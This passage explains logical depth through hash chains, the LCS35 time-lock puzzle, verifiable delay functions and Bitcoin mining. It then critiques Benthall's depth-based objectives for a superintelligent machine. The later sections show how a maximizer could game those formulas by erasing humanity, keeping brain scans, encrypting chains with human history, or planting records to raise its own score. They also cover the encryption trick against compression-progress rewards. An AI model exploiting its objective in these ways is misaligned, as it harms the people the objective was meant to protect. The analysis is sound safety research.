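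If an automaton starts from one black cell, its row after n steps can be 2n + 1 cells wide, so simulating every row up to that point takes on the order of n² updates. Under rule 158, each row repeats a simple pattern, so a program can write down row n directly in about n steps, even though the rows together form an intricate-looking triangle. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for rule 30, whose rows look irregular. There may be no shortcut, or people may not have looked in the right place.

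Zwirn and Delahaye call a function f irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n must, on the way, produce data from which one can quickly get f(1), f(2) and so on in order. "Quickly" means in a time that becomes negligible compared with the average time per step of the most efficient step-by-step program. The definition doesn't require every program to pass through exactly the same states, because a program could work with a slightly disguised version of each state and convert the last one at the end. They prove that if f is irreducible, no program can compute f(n) faster than the most efficient step-by-step program, apart from a constant factor.

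They leave it as an open problem to prove that any particular function is irreducible, and suggest candidates including rule 30, the decimal digits of 2^n and the nth prime number. At least two of these have shortcuts. Repeated squaring reaches 2^n much faster than doubling n times, because it skips nearly all the smaller powers. Methods that count the primes below a given number without listing them can find the nth prime in far fewer than n steps. A hash chain is a better candidate than either, since cryptographers design hash functions to have no exploitable structure. But the mistake is easy to make, which is a reason for some caution about any claim that a computation has no shortcut.

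An irreducible process doesn't necessarily have deep outputs. Zwirn and Delahaye consider defining irreducibility by the logical depth of each state, but reject the idea because of functions whose only values are 0 and 1. Such a function might be irreducible, yet a single bit is never deep. Irreducibility also requires considering a program that works for every n, whereas the depth of a particular state can depend on a program written for that state alone. For example, the single digest is shallow even if the chain that leads to it is irreducible. The spaced chain is deep because it keeps so many separate results that no short program can contain them all.

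### What anyone could learn from the digests

Digest number 2^40 is what we get when we start with a row of zeros and apply SHA-256 repeatedly, 2^40 times. Nobody needs to know this value, and no other question is known to depend on it. By contrast, a table of planetary positions describes the planets, and an entry in the halting sequence may settle a conjecture. A good hash function mixes its input so thoroughly that its digests have no useful relation to anything else. They would look just as random if the seed were a novel or a description of humanity.

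This is a different problem from the lack of a shortcut. A detailed weather simulation may have no shortcut either, but people want the result because it concerns tomorrow's weather. If we changed one constant in SHA-256, all thousand digests would change, but they would almost certainly be just as deep, and we would learn just as little from them.

The digests show that somebody has spent a long time computing them, which can occasionally be useful. Solana publishes digests from regular points in the chain as what it calls a proof of history, so that other computers can confirm that time has passed. With a thousand cores, they can check the thousand intervals simultaneously, in seven hours instead of 300 days. Shoup notes that this clock is imprecise, because faster hardware produces the same chain sooner, and that checking the chain takes as many hashes in total as making it. He also finds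 little evidence that the clock speeds up Solana's method of reaching agreement.

Solana also hashes some transaction records into the chain together with the previous digest, which fixes their order. People care about the transactions, but the random details in them add no depth, because a program that outputs the chain has to contain those details as data. The chain would take almost exactly as long to compute without the transactions.

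## The LCS35 time-lock puzzle and the Bitcoin blockchain

People have already run longer computations than the thousand-part hash chain. A desktop computer ran for more than three years to solve LCS35, a cryptographic puzzle. Machines around the world have been mining Bitcoin since 2009, and Vidal and Delahaye cite the resulting blockchain as an example of great depth. However, the solution to LCS35 is shallow, and the depth of the blockchain depends on how we count steps.

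### A puzzle designed to take 35 years

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary by filling a time capsule. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest supplied a puzzle meant to take another 35 years to solve, and the laboratory would open the capsule once somebody solved it, as Rivest (2019) recounts in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*.

The design goes back to *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, in which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) looked for a way to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a certain time. They wanted decryption to require a task that extra computers can't speed up. Encrypting the message with a short key and throwing the key away doesn't meet this requirement, because a thousand computers can search for the key a thousand times as fast as one. A lucky guess can also end the search early.

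The LCS35 puzzle uses repeated squaring. The puzzle's maker multiplies two secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n along with a number t. The task is to find the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by n. A solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, squares that, and so on, for t squarings. Each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

For LCS35, n has about 2,000 bits and t is about 80 trillion. Rivest combined the answer with a short message, bit by bit, and published the result, so anyone with the answer could recover the message.

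Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the answer on 15 April 2019, after three years and three months of computation. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, he used an ordinary Intel desktop processor. It must have averaged about 780,000 squarings per second. A team called Cryptophage finished less than a month later. Its computation took only two months, at about 15 million squarings per second, because it used a better squaring algorithm on a programmable chip. The decrypted message began "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!".

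MIT CSAIL quotes Rivest as saying that nobody had found a way to avoid the 80 trillion squarings, but that each squaring now needed fewer resources than he had predicted. He has since set a new puzzle, which should take at least 15 years to solve.

### Why three years of squaring left no depth

Anyone who knows the primes p and q can avoid the repeated squaring. If p = 3, q = 11 and t = 10, then n = 33. Starting from 2, squaring ten times modulo 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The shortcut uses (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. By Euler's theorem, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 20 steps, so we can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 20. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 = 16.

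For LCS35, reducing the exponent takes about 46 squarings, because each one doubles the power to which 2 is raised. Raising 2 to the reduced exponent takes about 2,000 more. Fabrot's processor could have done all this in about 3 milliseconds. This is how Rivest could prepare the puzzle without solving it first.

The slow program for computing the answer squares 80 trillion times and has to contain n, which is about 2,000 bits long. The fast program contains p and q instead, which are about 1,000 bits each and together take up no more space than n. The instructions for the shortcut might add 200 bits. At s = 300, the fast program is therefore near-minimal, and the answer is shallow.

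The answer would be shallow even without the primes, because a program can simply print it, as it can a single digest. But the primes also make a much longer record shallow. If Fabrot had kept a thousand evenly spaced intermediate results, about two million bits in all, the record would resemble the spaced hash chain, and a program that contained all of it would be far too long to be near-minimal. But the program with the primes can compute each result separately in a few milliseconds, and the whole record in about three seconds.

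As with Shanks's digits of π, depth depends on the fastest concise program that produces the output, not on the work actually spent. In Rivest and colleagues' scheme, the puzzle's maker erases the primes p and q after preparing it, but a program that contains them still counts when measuring depth. An agent without the primes would overestimate the depth of the thousand-result record by a factor of about 40 million.

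Relative depth describes the solver's position better. Given n, the slow program needs only t and a short loop. A program that takes the shortcut has to include one of the primes, which adds about 1,000 bits, and can find the other by division. At s = 300, the answer is therefore probably about 80 trillion squarings deep relative to the puzzle. Fabrot saved other solvers three years of work, but only because they started from n.

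*Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* mentions a similar effect in other families of problems, where generating a problem together with its solution can be easier than generating the problem and then solving it. A depth maximizer would have to watch for this whenever it relied on a hard problem that someone else set.

### Slow to compute, quick to check

Checking the end of a hash chain requires recomputing the whole chain. The maker of LCS35 can check an answer in milliseconds, but only by using the primes. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) defines functions whose results anyone can check quickly. Computing such a function must take about t sequential steps, even with many processors. The time to check a result may grow only like a power of log t, and it must be infeasible to find a wrong result that passes.

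Their example is a lottery that draws its winning number from closing stock prices. A trader who can nudge a few prices in the last seconds could compute the draw for every combination of those prices and pick the best one. If the draw takes an hour to compute, the market will have closed before the trader knows which combination to choose. The other players still want to check the draw without spending an hour on it.

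Square roots modulo a prime have roughly the right property, since finding one takes many multiplications and checking it takes one. But the number of multiplications depends on the length of the prime, so a longer delay needs a longer prime. A better method uses the squarings of LCS35 and adds a short proof of the result.

In the example with n = 33, suppose a solver announces the answer 16 and the checker picks a random prime, say 7. Since 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2, the solver supplies the remainder when 2^146 is divided by 33, which is 31. The checker raises 31 to the 7th power, multiplies by 2^2, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 16, which matches the answer. For 80 trillion squarings, the checker would use a much larger prime but would still need only a few hundred multiplications. A solver with a wrong answer almost certainly could not supply a number that passes.

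MIT CSAIL calls LCS35 a verifiable delay function, but Boneh and colleagues distinguish such functions from time-lock puzzles, because the maker of a time-lock puzzle needs a secret to prepare and check it.

Such proofs would only partly help with the charlatan who pads a short computation. A judge can use one to quickly confirm that a string is what a stated long computation would produce. But the proof doesn't show that anyone ran the computation, since someone who knows the primes could produce both the string and the proof almost at once.

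Some designs replace remainders with other mathematical objects, for which nobody knows the number corresponding to (p − 1)(q − 1). That number still exists, and a program can contain it. If it has 1,000 bits, a record of any length becomes shallow once s is somewhat above 1,000. The depth of a spaced hash chain declines gradually as s rises, so a depth maximizer that wanted robust depth would do better with hashes.

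### The winning numbers in the blockchain

Vidal and Delahaye write that the Bitcoin blockchain has great logical depth, that this makes it almost impossible to falsify, and that it is a practical example of the link between depth and intrinsic value. The blockchain is a public ledger of payments, and the network adds a new block about every ten minutes. Each block contains the hash of the previous one and is valid only if its own hash, read as a number, is below a target. So computers called miners try one arbitrary number after another in the block's free fields until one, the winning number, makes the hash low enough.

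The network publishes a difficulty figure, and finding a winning number takes on average that figure times 2^32 hashes. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion from 27 November 2026. This means about 6.2 × 10^23 hashes per block, or roughly 2^79. (The implied speed of the network, about 1.04 × 10^21 hashes per second, gives the same result over ten minutes.)

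Only about one number in 2^79 wins, so a program that lists the winning number is about 79 bits longer than it needs to be. A shorter program can leave out those bits and try every way of filling them in, though it may need an extra bit or two if several candidates pass. The arithmetic is the same as for the protein chains, where a search recovered 37 bits.

According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026), the difficulty peaked at 155.97 trillion in October 2025 and was down to 124.93 trillion in June 2026. The saving per block hardly changed, going from 79.1 to 78.8 bits. At the current difficulty, a program for a year of blocks (about 52,560) could save about 4.2 million bits by doing 3.3 × 10^28 hashes. If nobody knows a better way to find winning numbers, the year's record on a serial machine at s = 300 is about 30 trillion times as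 deep as the thousand-part hash chain.

But this depth falls very quickly as s rises. Storing part of a digest in a hash chain saves no time, but each stored bit of a block's winning number halves the search for that block. The best use of extra bits is therefore to spread them over all the blocks.

| Bits stored per block | Extra bits for the year | Hashes left | Time for the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
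| 0 | 0 | 3.3 × 10^28 | 1 year |
| 10 | 526,000 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 9 hours |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 3.1 × 10^22 | 30 seconds |
| 40 | 2.1 million | 3.0 × 10^16 | 30 microseconds |
| 79 | 4.2 million | about 50,000 | almost none |

A program that stores about half of the missing bits in the blockchain has about a trillionth of the work left, compared with half for a program that stores about half of a spaced hash chain.

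### A deep record of nothing in particular

If this estimate holds, Vidal and Delahaye are right about the depth, at least on a serial machine. But the depth comes from only 79 bits, the ones the search recovers, out of more than ten million in a full block. The rest are mostly payments, which a program can copy or rebuild quickly. For example, an owner's private key is no longer than the matching public key, and a program that contains it can often regenerate the owner's signatures at once, much as a program that contains the primes can regenerate the answer to LCS35.

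The winning numbers matter only because they passed the test, and any other number that passed would have done as well. A block without users' payments takes exactly as much searching as a full one, so a depth maximizer in charge of the network could mine empty blocks and lose almost no depth.

The search is useful because it makes the ledger hard to forge, as Vidal and Delahaye observe. Someone who wanted to change an old payment would need to find a new winning number for that block and every later block, since each contains the hash of the one before. Meanwhile, the other miners would keep extending the original chain.

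However, this makes the work valuable as a lock, which people use to protect something else. A bank that everyone trusted could keep the same list of payments without any search, and the list would be just as informative with almost none of this depth. The fall in difficulty between October 2025 and June 2026 made each new block about 20 percent less deep, but the payments in those blocks were no less important to the people who sent them.

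The amount of searching also has little to do with the fees users pay to have their transactions recorded. In the 13 days up to 27 November 2026, miners searched mainly to earn new coins. BTC Mining Markets counted 6,300 newly issued bitcoins for the 2,016 blocks in that period, compared with 38.69 bitcoins in transaction fees.

### Total work and sequential time

Bitcoin mining is the kind of search that Rivest and colleagues rejected for their puzzle, since a thousand machines find a winning number a thousand times as fast as one. The network compensates by adjusting the difficulty every 2,016 blocks to keep the long-run time per block at about ten minutes. In those same 13 days the blocks came every 9 minutes and 18 seconds on average, so the difficulty rose by 7.61 percent. Adding machines thus increases the work per block without shortening the long-run time. A single block now takes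 over a hundred million times as much computing as Fabrot's solution did.

The parallel version of depth, which the physicist Jon Machta developed in *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, measures sequential time instead of total work. He counts the steps the fastest feasible simulation takes to produce a typical state of a system, not counting steps to generate random bits. His reference machine has many processors that share one memory. It can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on.

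An object that grows one piece at a time may still have little parallel depth. Machta describes a model in which each particle starts at the centre of a cluster, wanders at random and sticks where it first steps outside. The clusters are nearly circular, so a parallel algorithm can place all the particles at roughly the right distance from the centre and then correct the mistakes. It builds a cluster of 10,000 particles in about 10 parallel steps. When the particles wander in from outside instead, they form long branches, and nobody has found a comparable speedup.

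Total work and parallel depth can rank things in opposite orders. In a deliberately crude comparison, Machta estimates total work by multiplying an object's mass by the time a simulation would have to cover. The Sun has a mass of 10^30 kilograms and might need a million simulated years to reach a typical state, which gives 10^36. For the biosphere he uses a generous 10^20 kilograms and a billion years, because accidents from early in life's history still affect it, which gives 10^29. By this estimate, the Sun takes ten million times as much work, but the biosphere is a thousand times as deep. An agent that wanted parallel depth would therefore have much more reason to care about life than one that wanted total work.

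The number of processors has to be limited, because with exponentially many, every history would be short. Machta lets the number grow as a fixed power of the system's size. The blockchain has several trillion bits, and the square of that is more than 10^25, enough processors to try all 6.2 × 10^23 candidates for a block at once. The blocks still have to come in order, but each adds only a few dozen sequential hashes. The roughly 978,000 blocks since 2009 therefore require about 30 million sequential hashes, which the Intel core from the hash-chain benchmarks could compute in less than a second. By this measure, the thousand-part hash chain, with its 300 days of sequential work, is far deeper than the blockchain.

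These comparisons, like the serial ones, depend on unproved assumptions. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* notes that nobody has proved lower bounds on parallel depth, and that no problem with a reasonably fast serial solution has been proved to be inherently sequential.

Machta also considers strings that look random but take a long time to generate. He thinks they should have no depth, and suggests allowing a simulation to approximate the real distribution, so that coin flips can replace such strings. This might remove the depth of hash chains started from random seeds. But someone with seven hours to hash from one stored digest to the next could tell such a chain from coin flips, and Machta leaves open how close the approximation must be.

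Bitcoin's winning numbers have little parallel depth, although coin flips could not replace them because one quick check per block would expose the substitution. The results of a verifiable delay function, stored with their proofs, are harder to exclude because they take a long time to compute even on a parallel machine, and a quick check exposes any substitute. If nobody can shortcut the function, an agent that maximized Machta's depth could fill its memory with such results for arbitrary inputs.

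## Benthall's proposal to measure depth relative to humanity

A hash chain is equally deep whether or not any people exist. In 2014 Sebastian Benthall proposed measuring depth relative to humanity instead, in two posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He had just heard the philosopher Nick Bostrom speak in Berkeley about his book *Superintelligence*. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the safety of advanced AI, hosted the talk (MIRI 2014). The Future of Humanity Institute's tour schedule lists it on 12 September, and Benthall's first post followed within about a week.

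In that post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, Benthall asks what an all-powerful machine should optimize. He calls the machine a supercontroller and assumes only that it is extremely good at maximizing whatever function its makers give it. He wanted a function that would "preserve human history and its evolving continuity", unlike one that would lead the machine to kill everyone to make paperclips.

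### Two formulas

Let u be a description of the universe at some future time, and h a description of humanity at the time when the programmers set the objective. Benthall's second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, suggests that h should cover people's DNA, brain structure, culture and technology, and perhaps the whole historical record. D(u) is the ordinary depth of u, and D(u/h) is the depth of u when the program that produces it is given h as input.

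One commenter wondered whether D(u/h) is defined if something happens that nobody could predict from human history, such as an astronomical event. It is, because a program for u may contain any data that h lacks. Unpredictable details make the program longer without making it slow to run.

Benthall's first formula, which we can call the ratio, is

f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u).

Benthall saw that a machine maximizing D(u) alone might turn people into better computers and erase everything they had achieved. He meant the numerator to favour futures that are deep relative to humanity's starting point, and the denominator to penalize computation that doesn't use human history as input. He thought the penalty was so severe that the machine might become needlessly hostile to extraterrestrial life.

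The second post replaces the ratio with a difference:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h).

The difference D(u) − D(u/h) is the computing time that h saves. Benthall compares two timelines to explain it. In one, human life and thought continue for another couple of thousand years. In the other, crystals cover the Earth and use sunlight to make grey goo, a mass of self-replicating machinery that spreads through the galaxy. He stops both at the same depth, D(u). Knowing h doesn't help compute the grey goo, so D(u/h) equals D(u) and the difference is zero. The quickest way to compute the human future is to continue from h, so D(u/h) is smaller and the difference is positive.

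By the same reasoning, the ratio is 1 for the grey goo and less than 1 for the human future, which is the reverse of the intended ranking.

### Puzzle solvers, human computers and stored brains

A commenter, Manfred, asked why the best future should contain people. The machine could overwrite a human brain with a program that solves logic puzzles, or make its neurons encode how long other programs run. Benthall replied that these changes would increase D(u), the denominator, and so lower the score. But they would increase the numerator by the same amount, because h doesn't help solve arbitrary puzzles.

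Suppose that h is 100 units deep, that printing a description of any universe takes one unit, and that the reference machine is serial. If human history continues, adds 900 units of computation and loses nothing from its past, D(u) is 1,000 and D(u/h) is 901, so the ratio is 0.90. If the optimizing machine instead erases humanity and runs a hash chain for 900 units, both depths are 901 and the ratio is 1. A universe of crystal also has a ratio of 1, without the machine computing anything, because it takes one unit to print with or without h. Extraterrestrials with an unrelated history would bring the ratio closer to 1, so the machine would have no reason to attack them.

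Manfred next suggested that the machine could keep people alive as parts of a giant computer. Benthall named this the Universal Chinese Turing Factory, after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding them. He argued that the factory's results would owe little to humanity, since the people in it would be interchangeable cogs. He preferred what he called Montessori World, where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition, so that humanity itself is the algorithm. While writing this, he began to doubt that his formula expressed this preference. In fact, the formula favors the factory. The factory's puzzles take as long to solve with h as without it, while a program given h can produce the art faster, which lowers the numerator.

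Another commenter asked why the machine wouldn't scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a secure facility, kill everyone and start again. Benthall answered that starting again would waste the computation humanity had already done. He also compared the stored scans to ill people frozen until someone finds a cure, and was willing to count storing them as preserving human existence. Maximizing the ratio wouldn't protect the people or the scans. If the new history is unrelated to the old one and adds 900 units, the ratio is 0.90, the same as for the living civilization, and wiping the scans would raise it to 1.

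### Messages encrypted with humanity as the key

Manfred also gave an example from cryptography. Alice wants to send a deep message that will look shallow to Bob. She and her allies share a long, nearly random string. She uses it as a one-time pad, combining it with the message bit by bit, as in Bennett's example of two shallow strings that are deep together. Bob doesn't have the pad, so he sees only noise.

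Benthall replied that noise doesn't help compute anything. If y is random, he argued, D(x/y) should be about the same as D(x), because the fastest program for x still works when y is also available. He added that h is deep, unlike Alice's pad. His argument about random y holds for most strings x, but it fails for a string encrypted with y. The fastest program for such a string contains it and copies it out. Once y is available, a much shorter program exists, so the copying program is no longer near-minimal.

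The same thing can happen with h. Although h may be deep, it also contains plenty of random detail, such as the mutations that happened to survive. The machine could encrypt the 256,000 bits of the thousand-part hash chain with 256,000 incompressible bits from h. Without h, the result is noise, and a program can copy it in millions of steps. With h, the shortest known program runs the whole chain, about 10^15 hashes, and then encrypts the output with the bits from h. A program that skipped the chain would have to contain nearly all the digests. The ratio is therefore at least in the billions, although Benthall believed that it always lies between 0 and 1.

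To get this score, the machine would also have to destroy the pad. A universe that contained both the pad and the encrypted chain would be deep even for a program without h, so the denominator would be large. Any other deep part of h left behind would also increase the denominator, so an objective meant to preserve human history would give a powerful machine a reason to erase all of it.

Benthall came to accept that something was seriously wrong with the formula. During the exchange he tried adding D(h) to the numerator. With the figures above, this gives about 1 for the continuing civilization but 101 for the crystal, which is worse. He then considered minimizing D(u/h) alone, but feared "globe-flattening shallowness". He next suggested the difference, and remarked that it was like the opposite of his original proposal.

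### A ceiling on the difference

The difference is zero for crystal and for an unrelated hash chain, and it is negative for a chain encrypted with h. It also correctly favours the human timeline over the grey goo. But it has an upper limit, which can be proved by joining two programs, as in the proof of the slow growth law.

A fast near-minimal program for h, followed by one that turns h into u, takes D(h) + D(u/h) steps, plus a little overhead. D(u) is therefore at most about D(h) + D(u/h), which means that

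D(u) − D(u/h) ≤ D(h), approximately.

Benthall had proposed this bound in a comment under the first post, as a rough guess that D(x/w) is greater than D(x) − D(w). He didn't point out that it limits the formula he proposed a few lines later.

Strictly, the bound compares depths at slightly different significance levels, because the joined program's slack is the sum of the slack in its two parts. A machine that had to use one fixed level might exceed the bound by choosing strings whose depth falls sharply just above that level. Otherwise, the difference cannot exceed D(h), whatever happens after the programmers fix h. The table applies both formulas to the outcomes discussed so far.

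| Outcome | D(u) | D(u/h) | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal, no trace of humanity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated hash chain, no trace of humanity | 901 | 901 | 1 | 0 |
| Stored copy of h | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 |
| Stored copy of h and an unrelated hash chain | 1,000 | 901 | 0.90 | 99 |
| Living civilization that keeps its whole past | 1,000 | 901 | 0.90 | 99 |
| Hash chain encrypted with h, h erased | 1 | 901 | 901 | −900 |

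A stored copy of h already gets the maximum score. The living civilization's additional 900 units take just as long to compute with h as without it, so they cancel out. A civilization that lost some of its past would score less than the archive, however much it achieved afterwards.

A commenter on the second post came close to this result by imagining a machine that puts people into stasis pods and then superheats the moon. Benthall replied that heating the moon adds noise, which isn't deep. He thought the machine could do better by freezing humanity and making fractal grey goo, and estimated that D(u/h) would then be about D(u) − D(h). Putting his estimate into the formula gives D(h), so the goo adds nothing to what the frozen people provide.

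Since a record can keep nearly all the depth of a living thing, the machine would have no reason to keep anyone alive once it had safe scans. It might use the rest of the universe's resources to guard those scans.

Some of these scores change if the reference machine is parallel, because an unrelated hash chain can then run while another part of the program computes h. If the chain takes longer than D(h), both D(u) and D(u/h) equal the length of the chain, and the difference falls to zero even though the archive still contains h. Computations that build on h can't start until h has been computed, so they leave the difference at D(h). Parallel depth therefore lowers the score of long computations unrelated to humanity, as Benthall intended, but the plain archive still scores as well as a living civilization.

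Benthall mentioned that one could update h as history proceeds. This would raise the ceiling, since the new h would include later achievements, but h would also include any hash chains people had stored in the meantime. If the machine could influence the human record, it could raise its own ceiling by filling libraries with hash digests.

Another commenter suspected that small-scale physical properties such as temperature would dominate the formula, and that the quickest way to compute the future would bypass human brains, because brains and physics are both inefficient computers. Benthall suggested using a physics simulator as the reference machine, arguing that no computer built from our physics could be more efficient than our physics. But computers can predict some physical processes faster than they happen. A laptop can calculate a century of planetary positions in far less than a century,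 and a program for the physics simulator could simulate the laptop instead of the planets.

### Hashing humanity

One comment on the second post describes the difference as a formula that takes h, hashes it repeatedly and fills the universe with the result. The comparison is with key stretching, which protects passwords by making each guess slow to check. Percival explains that the number of operations in a search is the number of possible passwords multiplied by the operations per guess. With 2^40 possible passwords and 2^20 operations per guess, an attacker needs up to 2^60 operations, while the owner needs only 2^20. In the commenter's scenario, h corresponds to the password. A universe made by stretching h would be feasible to compute with h and infeasible without it, which seems to be exactly what the difference rewards. Another commenter added that the computation need not use any interesting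 features of h.

Benthall doubted that the comparison with a search was right, and the ceiling supports him. A program for u doesn't have to guess h, because it may contain a compressed description of h. It only needs the extra time, D(h), to unpack that description. Suppose the machine keeps h and adds a chain that starts from h and takes a million units to compute. D(u) is then 1,000,100 and D(u/h) is 1,000,001, so the difference is still 99.

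An ordinary hash chain scores almost nothing if the machine keeps the hashes and erases h, because the first step reduces all of h to a 256-bit digest, which a program can contain in place of h. Filling the universe with copies doesn't help either.

One version of the scheme does reach the ceiling. The machine hashes the number 1 followed by all of h, then the number 2 followed by all of h, and so on, until the digests together take up many more bits than the shortest description of h. The number has to come first because SHA-256 processes its input in order and carries forward only 256 bits of internal state. If h came first, a program could store the state after h instead of h. With the number first, every digest requires a fresh pass through h. If no shortcut exists, the shortest description of all these digests is a description of h plus the hashing rule, so D(u) includes D(h), and the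 difference is again about D(h).

This universe would contain no people and no readable record of them, since anyone who found the digests could recover the record only by guessing h. Hashing is therefore not the only best choice for a machine that maximizes the difference, although the original comment implied that it was. But the machine would have no reason to choose a library or a living civilization over a suitable set of hashes.

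### Does h contain human values?

Benthall expected his readers to object with an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky maintains that we shouldn't expect to compress human morality into a simple function, any more than we should expect to compress a large computer file to ten bits. He argues that if a superintelligent machine had every human value except the value we place on running our own lives, the result might be worse than death. He thinks we would never finish adding rules to exclude bad outcomes, because only human morality itself reliably leads to the same decisions as human morality.

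Benthall replied that he claimed only that his function would keep humanity in existence. A smaller set of functions would also lead to an acceptable life, and he did not claim that his was one of them. He also denied that his function was simple in Yudkowsky's sense, because it includes h. He argued that a thorough enough description of humanity must contain our values somewhere, even if we can't say which parts are values and which are noise.

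The archive is a problem for both replies. A machine that maximizes the difference would keep people in existence only if stored scans count as people. The machine could also store a description of someone's values without acting on them. If the part of h that records what people want were as long and as deep as a set of tide tables, the formula would give the machine equal reason to preserve either.

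One commenter asked why, if we already had h, we wouldn't just program the machine to preserve it. Maximizing the difference does nearly the same thing, but also permits illegible hashes. Another commenter, VAuroch, pointed out that the programmers would have to supply h before the machine could act, and that deciding what a full specification of humanity requires is already a large part of the problem of specifying human values. Benthall hoped that people could correct omissions if machines gained power slowly. The reply was that nobody would have a less flawed version of h to check against.

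Under the first post, a commenter had asked whether the formula would even prefer a future in which he doesn't stub his toe a minute from now. Benthall answered that humanity goes on existing while people stub their toes all the time. The commenter also feared that the machine would torture people, because they might create the most depth when pain made them think frantically. The difference doesn't reward new depth, so it gives the machine no reason to torture people, but it also gives it no reason not to.

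Benthall offered a variation for readers who wanted to protect one particular process, such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The variation replaces depth with a weighted average of the running times of all programs for a string, with shorter programs counting for more. If the weight halves with each extra bit, as is usual, this average is infinite for every string. For large k, adding k bits to a program can delay its output by more steps than any given computable function of k, while its weight falls only by a factor of about 2^k. The formula would then subtract infinity from infinity. Averaging the reciprocals of the running times would give a finite result, but fast programs would dominate it, much as they do in Bennett's definition.

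### Encryption and compression progress

Encryption had already come up in a dispute over another simple objective. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding an agent for compression progress, the number of bits it saves when it finds a better way to compress its past observations. He offered this as an explanation of curiosity, science and art. For example, a physicist with a long table of measurements of falling bodies could replace most of it with a short law and get a large reward. The physicist would get no reward for a record of coin flips, because nobody can compress it, and would soon get none for a string of zeros, because there is nothing more to discover in it.

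Critics imagined an agent that arranges for a device to encrypt simple data and later reveal the key. Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. The output looks random to the agent, which needs about a million bits to store it. Once the agent has the key, it needs only a few hundred bits, so it gains nearly a million bits of compression progress within seconds. It can then repeat the process with a new key. The agent must not know the key beforehand, but the device can generate one at random and reveal it later.

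This trick doesn't work on either of Benthall's formulas, because depth doesn't depend on what an agent has discovered so far. The encrypted zeros have a short, fast program from the start, so revealing the key doesn't change their depth. A machine can exploit the ratio in a different way, by encrypting something deep with h and then destroying h. Neither trick works on the difference, but maximizing it gives a machine with a safe archive no reason to learn anything more. Schmidhuber's agent would at least have a reason to keep looking for regularities, although it might plant most of them itself.

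## Ranking images and short strings by decompression time

No algorithm computes depth in general, so a real agent built to maximize depth, whether plain or relative to humanity, would have to maximize an estimate. Researchers have tried several estimates, and an agent rewarded according to them would have little reason to build hash chains.

### Why nobody can confirm that a string is shallow

We could try to find the depth of a million-bit string at s = 300 by running all programs of up to about a million bits in parallel and seeing which ones print it. However long we waited, some short programs would still be running. If one of them later printed the string, it might disqualify all the fast programs we had already found. To rule this out, we would have to know which programs never halt, and there is no general method for determining that. Bennett concludes that a string that seems random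 and shallow might be the output of a short, very slow program.

The problem affects proofs of shallowness more than proofs of depth. We can prove that a string is deep by running every program short enough to qualify and finding that none prints it quickly. This search is impractically large, as in the case of the charlatan, but finite. To prove that a string is shallow, we usually have to show that no much shorter program prints it. Chaitin proved that any system of axioms has a limit above which it can't establish the complexity of any particular string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. Nobody could therefore prove that a particular sequence of a million coin flips is shallow, although it almost certainly is.

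### What one extra bit can do

Even if the agent knew the exact depth of every string, the answers would depend on the significance level. For the strings that Antunes and colleagues constructed, increasing the significance level by a single bit changes the depth enormously.

At s = 0, only the shortest programs for a string count, and no computable function bounds how long they run. If one did, we could compute K(x) by running every program of up to slightly more than n bits for that long and taking the length of the shortest one that prints the string. But no algorithm computes K(x). Once s is slightly above n, a program that copies out the string always qualifies, so the depth is at most on the order of n log n steps. Raising s from 0 to that point takes only about n increases of one bit, so at least one of them must account for at least 1/n of the total fall in depth, and no computable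 function bounds that drop either.

The theorem says that such strings exist, not that they are common. The spaced hash chain, for one, loses its depth gradually.

Fixing a time limit t avoids the need to choose s. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) defines computational depth, differently from Sunehag, as the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, minus K(x). For the thousand-part hash chain and a limit of one second, no known program is much shorter than a list of the digests, so the difference is about 256,000 − 5,000 = 251,000 bits. Doubling the distance between digests wouldn't change it. An agent maximizing this difference would therefore space its digests just far enough apart to exceed the limit, and use the time it saved to make more of them. It still couldn't calculate its score, because the formula contains K(x).

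### Timing the decompression of images

In *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010), Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel made what they believed was the first practical use of logical depth. They replaced the shortest program with the smallest file that ordinary compression software could make, and the program's running time with the time taken to decompress it.

They chose 56 black-and-white images of 600 by 600 pixels, including faces, handwriting, circuit boards, fractals, blank squares and random noise. They saved each image as a PNG and shrank the files another 10 to 20 percent with two optimizing programs. To get steady timings, they switched off wireless and other background services, warmed up the processor, cleared the memory cache and averaged at least 30 runs, each in a different random order.

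The times fell into eight clearly separate groups. Microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals were in the slowest group. Noise was in the second-fastest group, next to the blank images, although its files were among the largest. In another test, Zenil and colleagues kept adding random lines to a white image until it was almost all black. The decompression time rose quickly, levelled off, and fell again as the lines merged. So the method ranks both order and noise low, as Bennett wanted.

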